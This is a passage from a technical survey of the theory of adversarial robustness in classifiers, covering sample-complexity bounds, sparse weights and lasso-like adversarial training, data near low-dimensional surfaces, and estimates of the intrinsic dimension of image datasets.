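The extra term comes from the penalty in the robust score, y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁. The correlation of the robust scores with the random signs consists of the ordinary correlation and ε‖w‖₁ times the average of the signs. The average of n random signs is typically about 1/√n in size, and ‖w‖₁ is at most W·d^(1/q), which equal weights attain. The extra term is therefore typically at most about εW·d^(1/q)/√n.

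Yin and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. The adversarial complexity is at least the ordinary complexity, and at least a constant times the extra term. The proof flips all the random signs and replaces w by −w, which leaves the ordinary correlation and the expected maximum unchanged but reverses the sign of the adversary's part. The average of the two maxima is at least the maximum of the averaged expression, in which the adversary's part cancels, so the adversarial complexity is at least the ordinary one. A similar step isolates the adversary's part and gives the other bound.

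At d = 3,072, the factor d^(1/q) is 55 for p = 2 and 15 for p = 1.5. For p = 1 it is 1, so the extra term is only εW/√n. Limiting the sum of absolute weights excludes the dense weight vectors that an adversary can exploit, such as the one above that lost 1.74, whose sum is 55.

The remaining logarithmic dependence on d comes from ordinary learning. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) bounds the standard complexity for p = 1 by W√(2 log(2d)/n) times the largest input value. Suppose that pixels run from −1 to 1, that d = 3,072, and that some classifier with a weight sum of 1 gives every example a score of at least 0.5. On this scale the usual CIFAR-10 attack has ε = 0.063, which leaves a robust margin of 0.437. Without the term that accounts for unlucky samples, the bounds guarantee 10% error after about 28,000 examples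 with no adversary and 38,000 with one. If the smallest score is only 0.1, the bound with an adversary requires more than seven times as many examples as the bound without one. Even with sparse weights, the bounds therefore require many more examples for robust learning when the margin is barely larger than the attack.

#### Other attack norms

Awasthi and colleagues extend the result to attacks in any ℓr norm. The factor d^(1/q) becomes d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p) or 1, whichever is larger, and their upper bound is half that of Yin and colleagues. The extra term does not depend on the dimension when 1/r + 1/p is at least 1. For a sup-norm attack, this requires p = 1. For a Euclidean attack, limiting the Euclidean length of the weights is enough, so a Euclidean adversary gives no reason to prefer sparse weights.

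They therefore recommend a penalty on the weights with p no larger than r*, where 1/r + 1/r* = 1. Any larger p reintroduces a power of d into the complexity.

#### What the extra term says about sample size

The lower bound on complexity does not prove that robust linear classifiers need more data in high dimension. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that Yin and colleagues give upper bounds on the data needed, which do not show that any learner must use that much. The following argument, which is not from the paper, gives a more specific reason for caution.

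The adversary lowers a linear classifier's score on every example by the same amount, ε‖w‖₁, so the gap between the average score on the training set and the average on fresh data is the same with or without the adversary. The Rademacher complexity rises only because its random signs don't sum to exactly zero, and the actual gap doesn't involve these signs.

Errors are harder to analyze than average scores because the shift moves some examples across the margin. But the shift is a single number between 0 and εW·d^(1/q). For any fixed shift, the robust loss is an ordinary loss shifted by a constant, and its complexity is no larger than without an adversary. A fine grid of N shifts is enough to cover the whole range, and a guarantee that holds for all of them at once adds a term of order √(log N/n). This replaces the polynomial dependence on d with a logarithmic one. With unit-length weights,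 a margin of 0.1, ε = 8/255 and 50,000 examples, the extra term in the published bound adds about 16 percentage points to the guaranteed error, while the grid adds less than two.

So for linear classifiers, dense weights do harm mainly by reducing the robust margin. An experiment by Yin and colleagues is consistent with this. They adversarially trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images, using versions with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels that all had the same Euclidean length. The gap between training and test error under attack grew with the number of pixels. But they enlarged the images by replacing each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2. Moving each of the four by ε has the same effect as moving the original pixel by 2ε, at least on a classifier that weights the four equally. The larger images therefore faced a stronger attack relative to their content.

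In a second experiment, on 1,000 MNIST images, a penalty on the sum of absolute weights reduced the difference between training and test error, and larger penalties reduced it more. The same happened with a four-layer network trained on the full dataset. These results only partly support sparse weights, because a heavy penalty can also shrink the difference by making the classifier fit its training images less well.

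### Neural networks

An attack lowers a neural network's score by a different amount on each example, so the argument with a single shift does not apply. The extra term also appears in the known lower bounds. Yin and colleagues consider networks in which the product of the layers' spectral norms (the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector) is at most r. They show that the adversarial complexity of these networks is at least of order r(B + ε√d)/√n, where B is the typical Euclidean length of an input.

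Comparable upper bounds took longer to prove. Awasthi and colleagues bounded the complexity of networks with one hidden layer of m neurons, but with an extra factor of 1 + √(d(m + 1)·log 36). At d = 3,072 and m = 100, that factor is about 1,055, so offsetting it would take about a million times as many examples. Yin and colleagues had avoided such a factor by bounding an easily computed substitute for the robust loss. Limiting the sum of absolute weights in the first layer removes their bound's explicit dependence on the dimension, as it does for linear classifiers.

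Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, proved a bound for the true robust loss of deep networks that matches the best standard bound of its type up to logarithmic factors. Bounds of this type replace the infinitely many possible networks with a finite set that contains a close match for each. This is harder for robust loss because the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so two similar networks may have different adversarial examples. However, if x* is the worst perturbed input for one network, the other network's worst loss is at least its loss at x*, so the first network's worst loss exceeds the second's by at most the difference between their ordinary losses at x*. A finite set of weight matrices is therefore enough if it gives close matches on all perturbed inputs at once, and Xiao and colleagues show that such a set need not be much larger than in the standard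 case.

In their bound, the adversary appears only through the length of the inputs, which rises from B to at most B + ε√d for a sup-norm attack. If CIFAR-10 pixels average about a half with a standard deviation of a quarter, an image has a length of about 31. Since ε√d is 1.74, the bound rises by only 6%.

That is far too little to explain why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by about half between training and test images, as Schmidt and colleagues found. However, the bound by Xiao and colleagues compares networks with the same weight norms and margin, and adversarial training can change both. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), an earlier paper by Xiao's group, also gives upper and lower bounds that depend differently on depth and width. The theory therefore does not establish how much data a deep network needs to be robust.

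### When a few coordinates carry the label

The two-Gaussian model has a sample-complexity gap of order √d because its signal is spread thinly over all coordinates. This changes if the same total signal is concentrated in a few coordinates. The figures below are calculated from the definitions, not taken from a paper. They use the first worked example's values, d = 10,000 and noise σ = 5. In that example, θ had 10,000 entries of ±1. Now let θ have 100 entries of ±10 in unknown positions and zeros elsewhere. Its Euclidean length is still 100.

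| Signal | Training examples | Weights kept | ε that cancels the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries of ±1 | 1 | all | 0.25 |
| 100 entries of ±10 | 1 | all | 0.25 |
| 100 entries of ±10 | 1 | larger than 15 | 3.9 |
| 100 entries of ±10 | 16 | larger than 5 | 10 |

Sparsity in the data does not help a learner that keeps all its weights. The 9,900 useless weights, each of typical size 4, still add up to about 39,500 in total size, and the adversary exploits them as before. Dropping every weight below 15 in size leaves about 43 weights, of which 16 belong to the signal. These give a typical standard error well below one in a million and a robust error of about five in a million at ε = 0.5. One example is therefore enough to make both errors low, whereas the dense signal needed many more examples for robustness.

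Trimming would not help with the dense signal. The same rule leaves about 32 weights there, and the standard error rises to about one in four. This is expected from the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, which applies to every learner, including those that trim.

A learner can find the signal entries once they are larger than the largest noise in the average of n examples, which is about σ√(2 log d/n). If s entries share a signal of length √d, each has size √(d/s). With σ² of order √d, as in the original model, finding all of them takes on the order of s·log d/√d examples. For s up to about √d, this is at most of order log d, compared with about √d for the dense signal. This requires the learner to know or guess that the signal is sparse.

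### Adversarial training as a sparsity penalty

Adversarial training can select the few useful coordinates by itself. The clearest theory concerns linear regression, where the learner predicts a number y instead of a class. The error on an example is the residual, y − ⟨w, x⟩, and a sup-norm adversary can always push the prediction further from y by ε‖w‖₁. The worst squared loss is then (|y − ⟨w, x⟩| + ε‖w‖₁)². Averaged over the training set, it equals

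(mean squared residual) + 2ε·(mean absolute residual)·‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁².

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) compares this with the lasso, a standard method that minimises the mean squared residual plus λ‖w‖₁ for a chosen λ. The lasso produces sparse weights because its penalty grows at the same rate however small the weight is. A coordinate gets a weight of exactly zero if using it would reduce the squared error by less than it would add to the penalty. The middle term above works in the same way. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the weights from the two methods were almost indistinguishable as the penalty varied. The paper proves that the solutions coincide, for a suitable λ, if the outputs are positive, the inputs average to zero and the weights are small enough. The same group had already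 observed the sparse solutions in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022).

Adversarial training differs from the lasso in one notable way when the data have more coordinates than examples, so that many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. The lasso approaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights only as λ goes to zero, while adversarial training reaches it exactly once ε falls below a threshold. For a single example with x = (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) and y = 1, that fit puts a weight of 1.25 on the first coordinate and zero on the others. Increasing the prediction toward 1 by some amount reduces the residual by the same amount and increases the adversary's part of the loss by ε/0.8 times that amount. A perfect fit is therefore best when ε is below 0.8, and all-zero weights are best when ε is above 0.8.

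The penalty must also match the attack. Ribeiro and colleagues show that the guarantee against sup-norm attacks worsens in proportion to √d for the interpolating solution with the smallest Euclidean length, which usually gives every coordinate some weight.

In simulations with sparse models in high dimension, *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (2020) found that adding an explicit lasso penalty to adversarial training improved both standard and robust test accuracy. The penalty built into adversarial training was evidently not always strong enough. Its strength depends on ε, while the best penalty for finding a sparse signal depends on the number of examples and coordinates.

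#### How fast the error falls

Adversarial training has a practical advantage over the lasso, because its radius can be chosen without knowing the noise level. The best λ for the lasso is proportional to the noise level, which the learner usually doesn't know. In adversarial training the mean absolute residual multiplies the penalty, so the penalty grows with the noise. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that a radius of order √(log d/n) works at every noise level. They also prove that, for a fixed noise level and a fixed weight sum, this radius gives a prediction error of at most order √(log d/n).

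*High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (Xie and Huo, 2024) obtains a faster rate by assuming that only s of the true weights are nonzero. The prediction error is of order s·log d/n, and no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case over such weight vectors. The paper also assumes the restricted eigenvalue condition, which keeps the s relevant coordinates from being nearly indistinguishable from combinations of the others. If the relevant coordinates come in known groups, training against perturbations that follow those groups can give a better bound.

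The constants in their theorem are very large. Their formula implies that with ten relevant coordinates, all uncorrelated, the bound falls below the error of always predicting zero only after about ten million examples. As with other bounds in this field, the rate at which it shrinks is more informative than its numerical value.

A more important limitation is that the theorem measures error on unperturbed inputs. It uses the adversary to find a sparse signal, with a radius chosen for that purpose. For d = 3,072 and n = 1,000, the radius is about half the typical size of a coordinate, and it shrinks like 1/√n as n grows, whereas a real attack has a fixed size. In another 2024 paper, *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, Xie and Huo found that adversarial training could recover the sparse set of relevant coordinates when the radius shrinks at this rate,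 but that its estimates of the weights are biased. They correct the bias by varying the perturbation size across coordinates, based on a first estimate made without an adversary.

These results show that adversarial training need not waste data when the signal is sparse. They do not by themselves bound the gap in sample complexity between robust and standard classification, where the adversary's part of the score is inside the loss function and an attack of fixed size may exceed aᵢ for most coordinates.

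### Sparse inputs with dense weights

An input can be sparse even if the classifier is not. Suppose each input has only 50 nonzero coordinates out of 3,072, but different inputs use different coordinates, so every coordinate matters for some inputs and the weights have to be dense. Let every weight have size 1/√3,072, or 0.018, and every nonzero coordinate have size 1 and the sign that favours the correct label. The score is then 0.90, and an adversary with ε = 8/255 can reduce it by 1.74, mostly by changing coordinates that were zero.

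A simple encoder prevents this by setting every coordinate smaller than a threshold t to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. If t is larger than ε and the nonzero coordinates are all larger than t + ε, no perturbation of size ε can change which coordinates are set to zero. The adversary can then alter the score only through the 50 nonzero coordinates, and the loss falls from 1.74 to 0.028. As with thresholding binary data, this works because no input values lie near the threshold.

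Sparse coding extends this idea to images that are sparse only when written as combinations of patterns from a dictionary, which a learner may fit to the data. The classifier then uses the coefficients of the few patterns in each combination. The same argument holds if the patterns are perpendicular and of unit length and the adversary is Euclidean. A perturbation of length ε changes each coefficient by at most ε, so the same patterns stay active if no coefficient's size is within ε of the threshold. The score then changes by at most ε times the Euclidean length of the active weights. If the patterns overlap, finding the sparse combination is an optimisation problem, and a small change in the input can replace one pattern with a similar one, so a guarantee also has to limit the overlap.

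### Sparse in another basis

Photographs have few zero pixels, but they are closer to sparse in bases such as wavelets, which describe an image through differences in brightness between neighbouring blocks at many scales. Sparsity in such a basis makes the signal easier to find, but it gives less protection against an adversary who perturbs pixels.

In the Gaussian example, suppose the 100 entries of ±10 are instead coefficients in a known basis whose patterns each spread evenly over all 10,000 pixels. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every such basis, so the learner finds the large coefficients as easily as before and its standard error does not change. But its weights on the pixels are now dense. With one example, and only coefficients above 15 kept, an attack of size ε = 0.32 reduces the average score to zero, compared with 3.9 when the signal was sparse in pixels. With 16 examples,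 the values are 1.2 and 10. Knowing the basis still saves examples, since the learner needs fewer of them to come close to the true weights. But even the true weights withstand an attack only about an eighth as large as when the signal is sparse in pixels.

Wavelets fall between these cases because their patterns vary in size. In Haar wavelets, the simplest kind, a pattern on a 2 × 2 pixel block has entries of ±1/2 and one on a 32 × 32 block has entries of ±1/32, so both have length 1. A sup-norm attack of 8/255 can change the first pattern's coefficient by 0.06 and the second's by 1.0. An encoder with one threshold for all coefficients would therefore need to set it above 1.0 and would lose most of the fine detail. Thresholds that grow with pattern size avoid this, but they protect a coarse coefficient only if it lies more than 1.0 from its threshold.

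## Data near a low-dimensional surface

The pixels of a photograph do not vary independently, because a change of lighting or viewpoint alters thousands of them together. Images may therefore lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values, just as a crumpled sheet of paper in a room is still two-dimensional. The intrinsic dimension k is the number of coordinates needed to describe such data locally. The codimension is d − k, where d is the dimension of the surrounding space, called the ambient dimension. An accurate classifier only has to be right on the surface, but a robust one must also be right in a tube around it. This tube has the full dimension d, so the number of examples needed for robustness could depend on either k or d.

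### The attacker's free directions

The simplest such surface is a flat subspace. Suppose that only the first k coordinates of an input vary and the other d − k are always zero, so x = (u, 0). A linear classifier has weights (a, b), split in the same way. Its scores on the input, and on the input after a perturbation (z₁, z₂), are

⟨w, x⟩ = ⟨a, u⟩

⟨w, x + z⟩ = ⟨a, u⟩ + ⟨a, z₁⟩ + ⟨b, z₂⟩.

The weights b do not appear in the first line, so they have no effect on standard accuracy. In the second line, a sup-norm adversary can use them to lower the score by ε‖b‖₁. If all weights are of similar size, this adversary gains about (d − k)/k times as much from the coordinates that are always zero as from those that contain the data. For d = 3,072 and k = 26, which is close to some estimates for CIFAR-10, this ratio is about 117. For a Euclidean adversary, the corresponding ratio is about 11.

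An on-surface attack moves an input along the surface, which turns it into another possible input and may bring it closer to a different class. An off-surface attack moves the input perpendicular to the surface. If the surface is flat, this takes the input farther from every real example, so any change of label is the classifier's mistake.

More training data does not remove the weights b, because each gradient step on a linear classifier adds a multiple of a training example to the weights, and the examples are zero in those coordinates. If the initial weights are random with standard deviation 1/√d, the absolute values of the entries of b sum to about 44, so a perturbation of 8/255 can lower the score by 1.4. If the weights start at zero, b stays zero.

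### What projecting first buys

A learner can also remove off-surface attacks by projecting every input onto the data subspace before classifying it. For a Euclidean adversary, this makes the problem k-dimensional. Projection never lengthens a vector, so a perturbation of length ε becomes one of length at most ε within the subspace. The combined classifier's robust error therefore equals its robust error against on-surface attacks. If the data have a density on the subspace, any k examples span it, so finding the subspace adds almost nothing to the number of samples needed.

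The same reasoning applies to sup-norm attacks if the subspace is spanned by k of the original coordinate axes. For example, if the two-Gaussian model is confined to 26 of 3,072 coordinates and its noise is scaled to match, the gap between robust and standard sample complexity is of order √26 (about 5) instead of √3,072 (about 55).

But if the subspace is tilted relative to the coordinate axes, projecting onto it can make a classifier more vulnerable to sup-norm attacks. Suppose all positive examples lie at a point v and all negative ones at −v, where v has length 1, a first entry of 0.707 and 3,071 other entries of 0.0128. Projecting onto the line through these points and classifying by sign gives a linear classifier with weights v. Its score at v is 1 and its weights sum to 39.9, so a perturbation of about 0.025 is enough to defeat it. A classifier that reads only the first coordinate withstands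 any perturbation below 0.707, which is 28 times larger. Its weights lie partly outside the data subspace, so such weights can make a classifier more robust to sup-norm attacks as well as less robust.

*Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2019) measures this effect with a number κ. The largest Euclidean length that a sup-norm perturbation of size δ can have after projection is κδ. κ is the largest sum of absolute entries of any unit-length vector in the subspace, so it lies between 1 and √d. For a subspace made of 26 coordinate axes, κ is 5.1, and an attack of size 8/255 has a projected length of at most 0.16. For any subspace that contains a uniformly grey image, κ is 55 and the projected length can reach 1.74.

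Awasthi and colleagues looked for a subspace with a small κ in CIFAR-10. They represented each colour channel separately as 1,024 coefficients of cosine waves. A 200-dimensional subspace captured more than 99% of the signal with κ between 19 and 21, compared with a maximum of 32. However, these values apply to an adversary who perturbs the cosine coefficients. If the adversary perturbs pixels instead, κ is 32 for any subspace containing the uniform image.

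Finding the subspace with the best trade-off between κ and lost signal is computationally hard, but Awasthi and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within constant factors of the best on both. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020) uses such projections to convert Euclidean guarantees into sup-norm ones. If a classifier provably withstands Euclidean perturbations of length 0.14 after a projection with κ = 20, it also withstands sup-norm perturbations of 0.007, or about 1.8/255.

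Real images lie near a subspace but not exactly on it, so projection also discards part of each image. In Prach and Lampert's experiments on CIFAR-10, keeping only the first 512 principal components left certified robust accuracy almost unchanged. However, they used 1-Lipschitz networks, which may have benefited little from removing off-surface directions.

### Covering a curved surface

Curved surfaces have no single projection that works everywhere, but nearest-neighbour classifiers adapt to them without one. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* models each class as a k-dimensional surface in d dimensions. Let R be half the distance between the closest surfaces of different classes. If every point on the surfaces has a training example of its own class within 2(R − ε), the nearest-neighbour classifier is correct everywhere within ε of the data. The proof uses the triangle inequality,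 as in the box-counting bound for the full cube, but here the examples only have to cover the surfaces. The number of examples this takes is proportional to the surfaces' k-dimensional volume divided by the k-th power of the covering distance, 2(R − ε).

With 10 boxes along each axis, that reduces the number of boxes from 10^3,072 to roughly 10^26. This is still more than any dataset could fill, but the exponent no longer contains d.

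When the surface is flat, moving an input a distance h perpendicular to it adds h² to the input's squared distance from every training example on the surface. The nearest of these examples therefore stays the same, whatever the value of d − k.

The paper analyses two parallel k-dimensional plates a distance of 2 apart. It compares nearest neighbours with an idealised form of adversarial training, a learner that is right within a distance of 1 of each training example and may answer arbitrarily elsewhere. The table applies the paper's formulas to k = 26. Each entry is the number of examples a learner needs to be right everywhere within ε of the plates, divided by the number nearest neighbours needs without an adversary.

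| ε | Nearest neighbours | Learner that guarantees only balls of radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 76 million |
| 0.25 | 42 | 155 million |
| 0.5 | 8,192 | 2.8 billion |

For nearest neighbours, the factor by which robustness increases the number of samples needed grows as (1 − ε)^(−k/2). It is small when the attack is much smaller than the gap and large when the attack is half its maximum size. The factor is the same for d = 30 and d = 3,072.

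Every learner, not only nearest neighbours, needs a number of examples exponential in k on some data of this kind. If we place the No Free Robustness construction, with its arbitrary rule on random bits, in the first 26 of 3,072 coordinates and set the rest to zero, the zeros don't change how many examples are needed. About 13 are still enough for standard learning, while 1% robust error still takes about 131 million.

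That construction also shows that a low intrinsic dimension is not enough by itself. Its inputs are a finite set of isolated points, which form a surface of dimension zero, but learning is still hard because there are so many points. A useful sample bound therefore needs a limit on the surface's size as well as its dimension.

When classes overlap, a single neighbour is unreliable, and a robust classifier needs a vote among many. Xiong and colleagues cite a result in which the number of voting neighbours must be of order √(dn log n) for n examples in d dimensions. Ignoring constants, that is about 41,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The factor d in such results usually measures how many different groups of examples a ball can pick out. A d-dimensional ball intersects a flat k-dimensional surface in a k-dimensional ball, so k can probably replace d for data on a subspace. With k =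 26, the number falls to about 3,750.

### When the ambient dimension comes back

The learner in the table's last column can use balls larger than the attack. If its guarantee extends only to the attack radius ε, the number of examples needed also depends on d. A point at height h above a flat surface is within ε of a training example only if the point directly below it is within √(ε² − h²) of that example. In high codimension, nearly all of the tube's volume is at heights close to ε. With 3,046 perpendicular directions, only about one part in 20 trillion of the volume is at a height below 0.99ε. Balls of radius ε around the training examples therefore cover almost none of the tube, even when they cover the whole surface.

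*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* proves a limit on how well a fixed number of examples can cover the tube around a k-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space. As d grows, the fraction of the tube covered by balls around the examples shrinks at least as fast as (2π/(d − k))^(k/2). The paper also gives a lower bound on the number of balls of radius 1 needed to cover the tube of radius 1 around a flat plate. This bound grows polynomially with d and exponentially with k. For a plate with sides of length 1, d = 3,072 and k = 26, it is about 10^35.

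Adversarial training may need less data than this bound suggests, because the bound assumes nothing about the classifier outside the balls, whereas a real network also generalizes to points beyond them. Larger balls also remove the dependence on d. If every point of a flat surface has a training example within 1.73ε, training at radius 2ε covers the whole tube, whatever the codimension. The classes must be far enough apart that the larger balls from different classes do not overlap. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) replaces the balls with Voronoi cells, the regions closer to one training example than to any other, which extend away from the surface.

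### Small volume and low dimension

A robust classifier can also exist when the data does not lie near a low-dimensional surface. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated on a set of small volume. They scale the data to fit in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 and consider Euclidean perturbations of length ε. If some classifier has robust error at most δ, then at least one class puts probability 1 − δ or more on a set whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−dε).

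To resist the attack, an input must lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to the input's class. In high dimension, removing a thin outer layer from a region removes almost all its volume. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions from 1 to 0.99 leaves only about four parts in 100 trillion of its volume. The Brunn–Minkowski theorem, a classical inequality about volumes, extends this to regions of any shape.

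The condition is much weaker than requiring the data to be low-dimensional, since that slightly smaller ball still has 3,072 dimensions. It can also hold only weakly. Pal and colleagues point out that if 95% of images show dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" is very robust but assigns the whole space to one class.

They also prove a partial converse. Suppose each class puts probability at least 1 − δ on its own set, and at most γ on the area within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has robust error at most δ + γ. Data with this structure avoid the known impossibility results, which apply to data spread fairly evenly over a high-dimensional sphere or cube. On such a sphere, almost every point is close to any set of reasonable size, including the set of a classifier's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes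 the impossibility results as a warning about geometry and leaves open whether real data have enough structure to avoid them. None of these theorems bounds the number of examples a learner needs.

Pal and colleagues construct a classifier for data on several linear subspaces, one per class. The classifier writes each input as a combination of a few training examples plus a small remainder, then takes a vote among the labels of those examples. They prove that around each input there is a region where the classifier uses the same examples and therefore gives the same answer. The region is a polyhedron and can extend very far in some directions. The training examples must span the subspaces, which takes k well-placed examples for a subspace of dimension k.

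On MNIST, they compared this classifier with randomized smoothing, a standard method that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. They scaled every image to length 1 and attacked the smoothed classifier with perturbations inside the polyhedra. Once the perturbations reached a length of about 0.4, the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell below 10%, the rate of random guessing, while their classifier still recovered the right class. The comparison favours their method, because the attacks stay inside the region where it has a guarantee. Their theory assumes that the training examples lie exactly on the subspaces, which may not be true of real images.

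For curved surfaces, some defences replace the linear projection with a generative model that maps an attacked image to a nearby realistic one. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists several from 2017 and 2018. These defences have no proof comparable to the one for linear projection, and Pal and colleagues warn that specialised attacks may break them. An adversary who knows the generative model can look for a small perturbation that makes it return an image of the wrong class.

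### Why trained networks stay vulnerable off the surface

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) extends the argument about untrained weights from linear classifiers to networks. When gradient descent trains only the first layer on data that lie exactly in a subspace, the part of each neuron's weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. For d = 3,072 and k = 26, if half the neurons are active on an input, the network's output changes by at least 0.5 per unit of distance in some direction perpendicular to the data. The result holds for any number of training examples.

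They also prove that moving along a single direction perpendicular to the subspace can flip the label of every input in it, provided enough neurons that favour the opposite label are active. Only the required distance depends on the input. The theorem needs a codimension of at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d) for m neurons, which by my calculation limits the network to 8 neurons at these dimensions.

 

The bound on length is also loose. If a quarter of all neurons are active and push the output toward the opposite label, the bound allows a perturbation about 45 times as long as the magnitude of the network's output, whereas an input with coordinates of typical size 1 has a length of only 55.

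Melamed and colleagues suggest two remedies that shrink the leftover weights. One is to start with weights of standard deviation 1/(d√2) instead of 1/√d, which limits the perpendicular rate of change to 1/√d, or 0.018. The other is weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below 1 at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, weight decay takes about 87,000 steps to reach the same limit. In an experiment on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights in the first layer made off-surface attacks harder but barely affected on-surface attacks.

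Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that leftover weights are not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. With the logistic loss, the trained weights keep growing, so after long enough training the fixed leftover weights no longer matter. In their model, the data form clusters, and each cluster has its own small random shift that points partly out of the shared subspace. The shift is the same for every example in a cluster, so it doesn't help distinguish examples within the cluster. The network still learns weights that respond to the shift. These weights act as extra bias terms on clean data, but an adversary can exploit them.

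Their theorem gives upper bounds on the size of the smallest successful attack once training has converged. When the shifts are about as long as the cluster centres, the Euclidean bounds for on-surface and off-surface attacks are of the same order, and the on-surface bound matches the earlier result of Frei and colleagues. With k fixed, the sup-norm bound for off-surface attacks shrinks to zero roughly like √(log d/d) as d grows, so doubling the height and width of an image nearly halves the bound.

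Images are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The shifts must be neither too large nor too small. One condition contains an unspecified constant, and if that constant is 1, the conditions can hold only when the intrinsic dimension is above about 60,000, even with two clusters. A simulation with an intrinsic dimension of 100 showed the predicted trends, so the conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

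Haldar and colleagues also tested the effect on images. They added grey borders to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, which increases d without adding information, and networks became easier to attack as the border grew. They then trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. Standard accuracy was about 99% at every size, and the estimated intrinsic dimension barely changed, but robust accuracy under sup-norm attack fell as the resolution rose.

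Part of this is due to the attack. At a fixed ε, a sup-norm adversary can make a perturbation with five times the Euclidean length on images 320 pixels wide as on images 64 pixels wide. The padding experiment is cleaner, because a classifier could crop the border and face the original problem without losing anything. The added vulnerability there comes from ordinary training, not from a lack of examples.

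They offer a similar explanation for why adversarial training needs so much data. Perturbed examples fill a d-dimensional region around the surface, and a representative sample of that region takes many more points than a sample of the surface. This is an intuition, not a theorem. The learner generates the perturbations itself, so they take computing time but no new examples. By the projection argument, the learner also need not sample the region if it can work out how to treat the perpendicular directions.

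### Bounds on network size

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves theorems about how large a network must be to represent a robust classifier when the classes lie at least 2ε apart in sup norm. These size requirements hold even if the network's weights are known in advance, and the theorems do not bound the number of examples needed to find those weights.

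A network with about N·d parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can robustly fit N training examples in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10, that is roughly 154 million parameters. Robustness on new inputs can require a number of parameters exponential in d, even when a linear classifier separates the classes perfectly. The proof uses a grid of points with arbitrary labels, much like the No Free Robustness construction. A learner that knew the labels in advance would need no examples, but it would still need a network large enough to store them.

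If the data lie on a suitably regular k-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues show that a network with about (√d/((1 − c)ε))^K parameters can withstand perturbations of size cε, where K is of order k·log d. With the hidden constants set to 1 and ε = 0.1, c = 0.3, d = 3,072 and k = 26, this is about 10^605 parameters, compared with 10^3,548 for the bound that doesn't assume such a surface. Both networks are too large to build, but the comparison shows how much low dimension could help. The result covers only perturbed inputs that stay on the surface, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to off-surface attacks.

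They also prove a lower bound of order (2ε√(d/k))^(−k/2) parameters and conclude from it that exponential growth in k is unavoidable. At d = 3,072 and k = 26, this expression exceeds 1 only if the classes can be less than 0.092 apart. The separation measured on CIFAR-10 is 0.212, and at that distance the bound places no useful limit on network size.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimated the dimension of the set of inputs that CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench assign to each class. More robust classifiers had lower-dimensional sets, although nobody had trained them to reduce the dimension. This correlation does not establish that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. For the most robust classifiers, one estimate gave a dimension of about 250, compared with about 10 for natural images, and another gave about 150, compared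 with about 24. Even these classifiers' sets therefore extend in many directions in which photographs do not vary.

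## Measured dimension and sparsity of image datasets

The bounds for data near a surface depend on the surface's dimension k, and the calculations above used k = 26 for CIFAR-10. That number is estimated from the distances between images, because nobody can list the coordinates along which photographs vary. Different methods give very different values, and the most common ones underestimate the dimension when it is high.

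### Dimension from nearest-neighbour distances

If the data spread evenly over a k-dimensional surface around a point x, the number of data points within a distance t of x grows like t^k. Doubling t doubles this number when k = 1, quadruples it when k = 2 and multiplies it by about 67 million when k = 26. The growth rate therefore gives an estimate of k.

The statisticians Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel turned this idea into the maximum-likelihood estimator in 2004. Let T₁, T₂, …, T_m be the distances from x to its m nearest neighbours, in increasing order. The estimate at x is

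k̂(x) = 1 / [average of ln(T_m/T_j) over j = 1, …, m − 1].

Each of the m − 1 closer neighbours lies within distance t of x with probability (t/T_m)^k. The logarithm of the ratio of T_m to such a neighbour's distance therefore has mean 1/k, and the formula estimates k as the reciprocal of the observed average.

For example, if the three nearest neighbours lie at distances 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, the two logarithms are ln(1.5/1.0) = 0.405 and ln(1.5/1.2) = 0.223. Their average is 0.314, and its inverse gives an estimated dimension of 3.2. With only the first two neighbours, the estimate is 1/ln 1.2, or 5.5. Because the estimate from a single point is noisy, the method averages over the whole dataset. With three neighbours, the local estimates are on average twice the true dimension, even under ideal conditions, so the usual correction averages their inverses and inverts the result.

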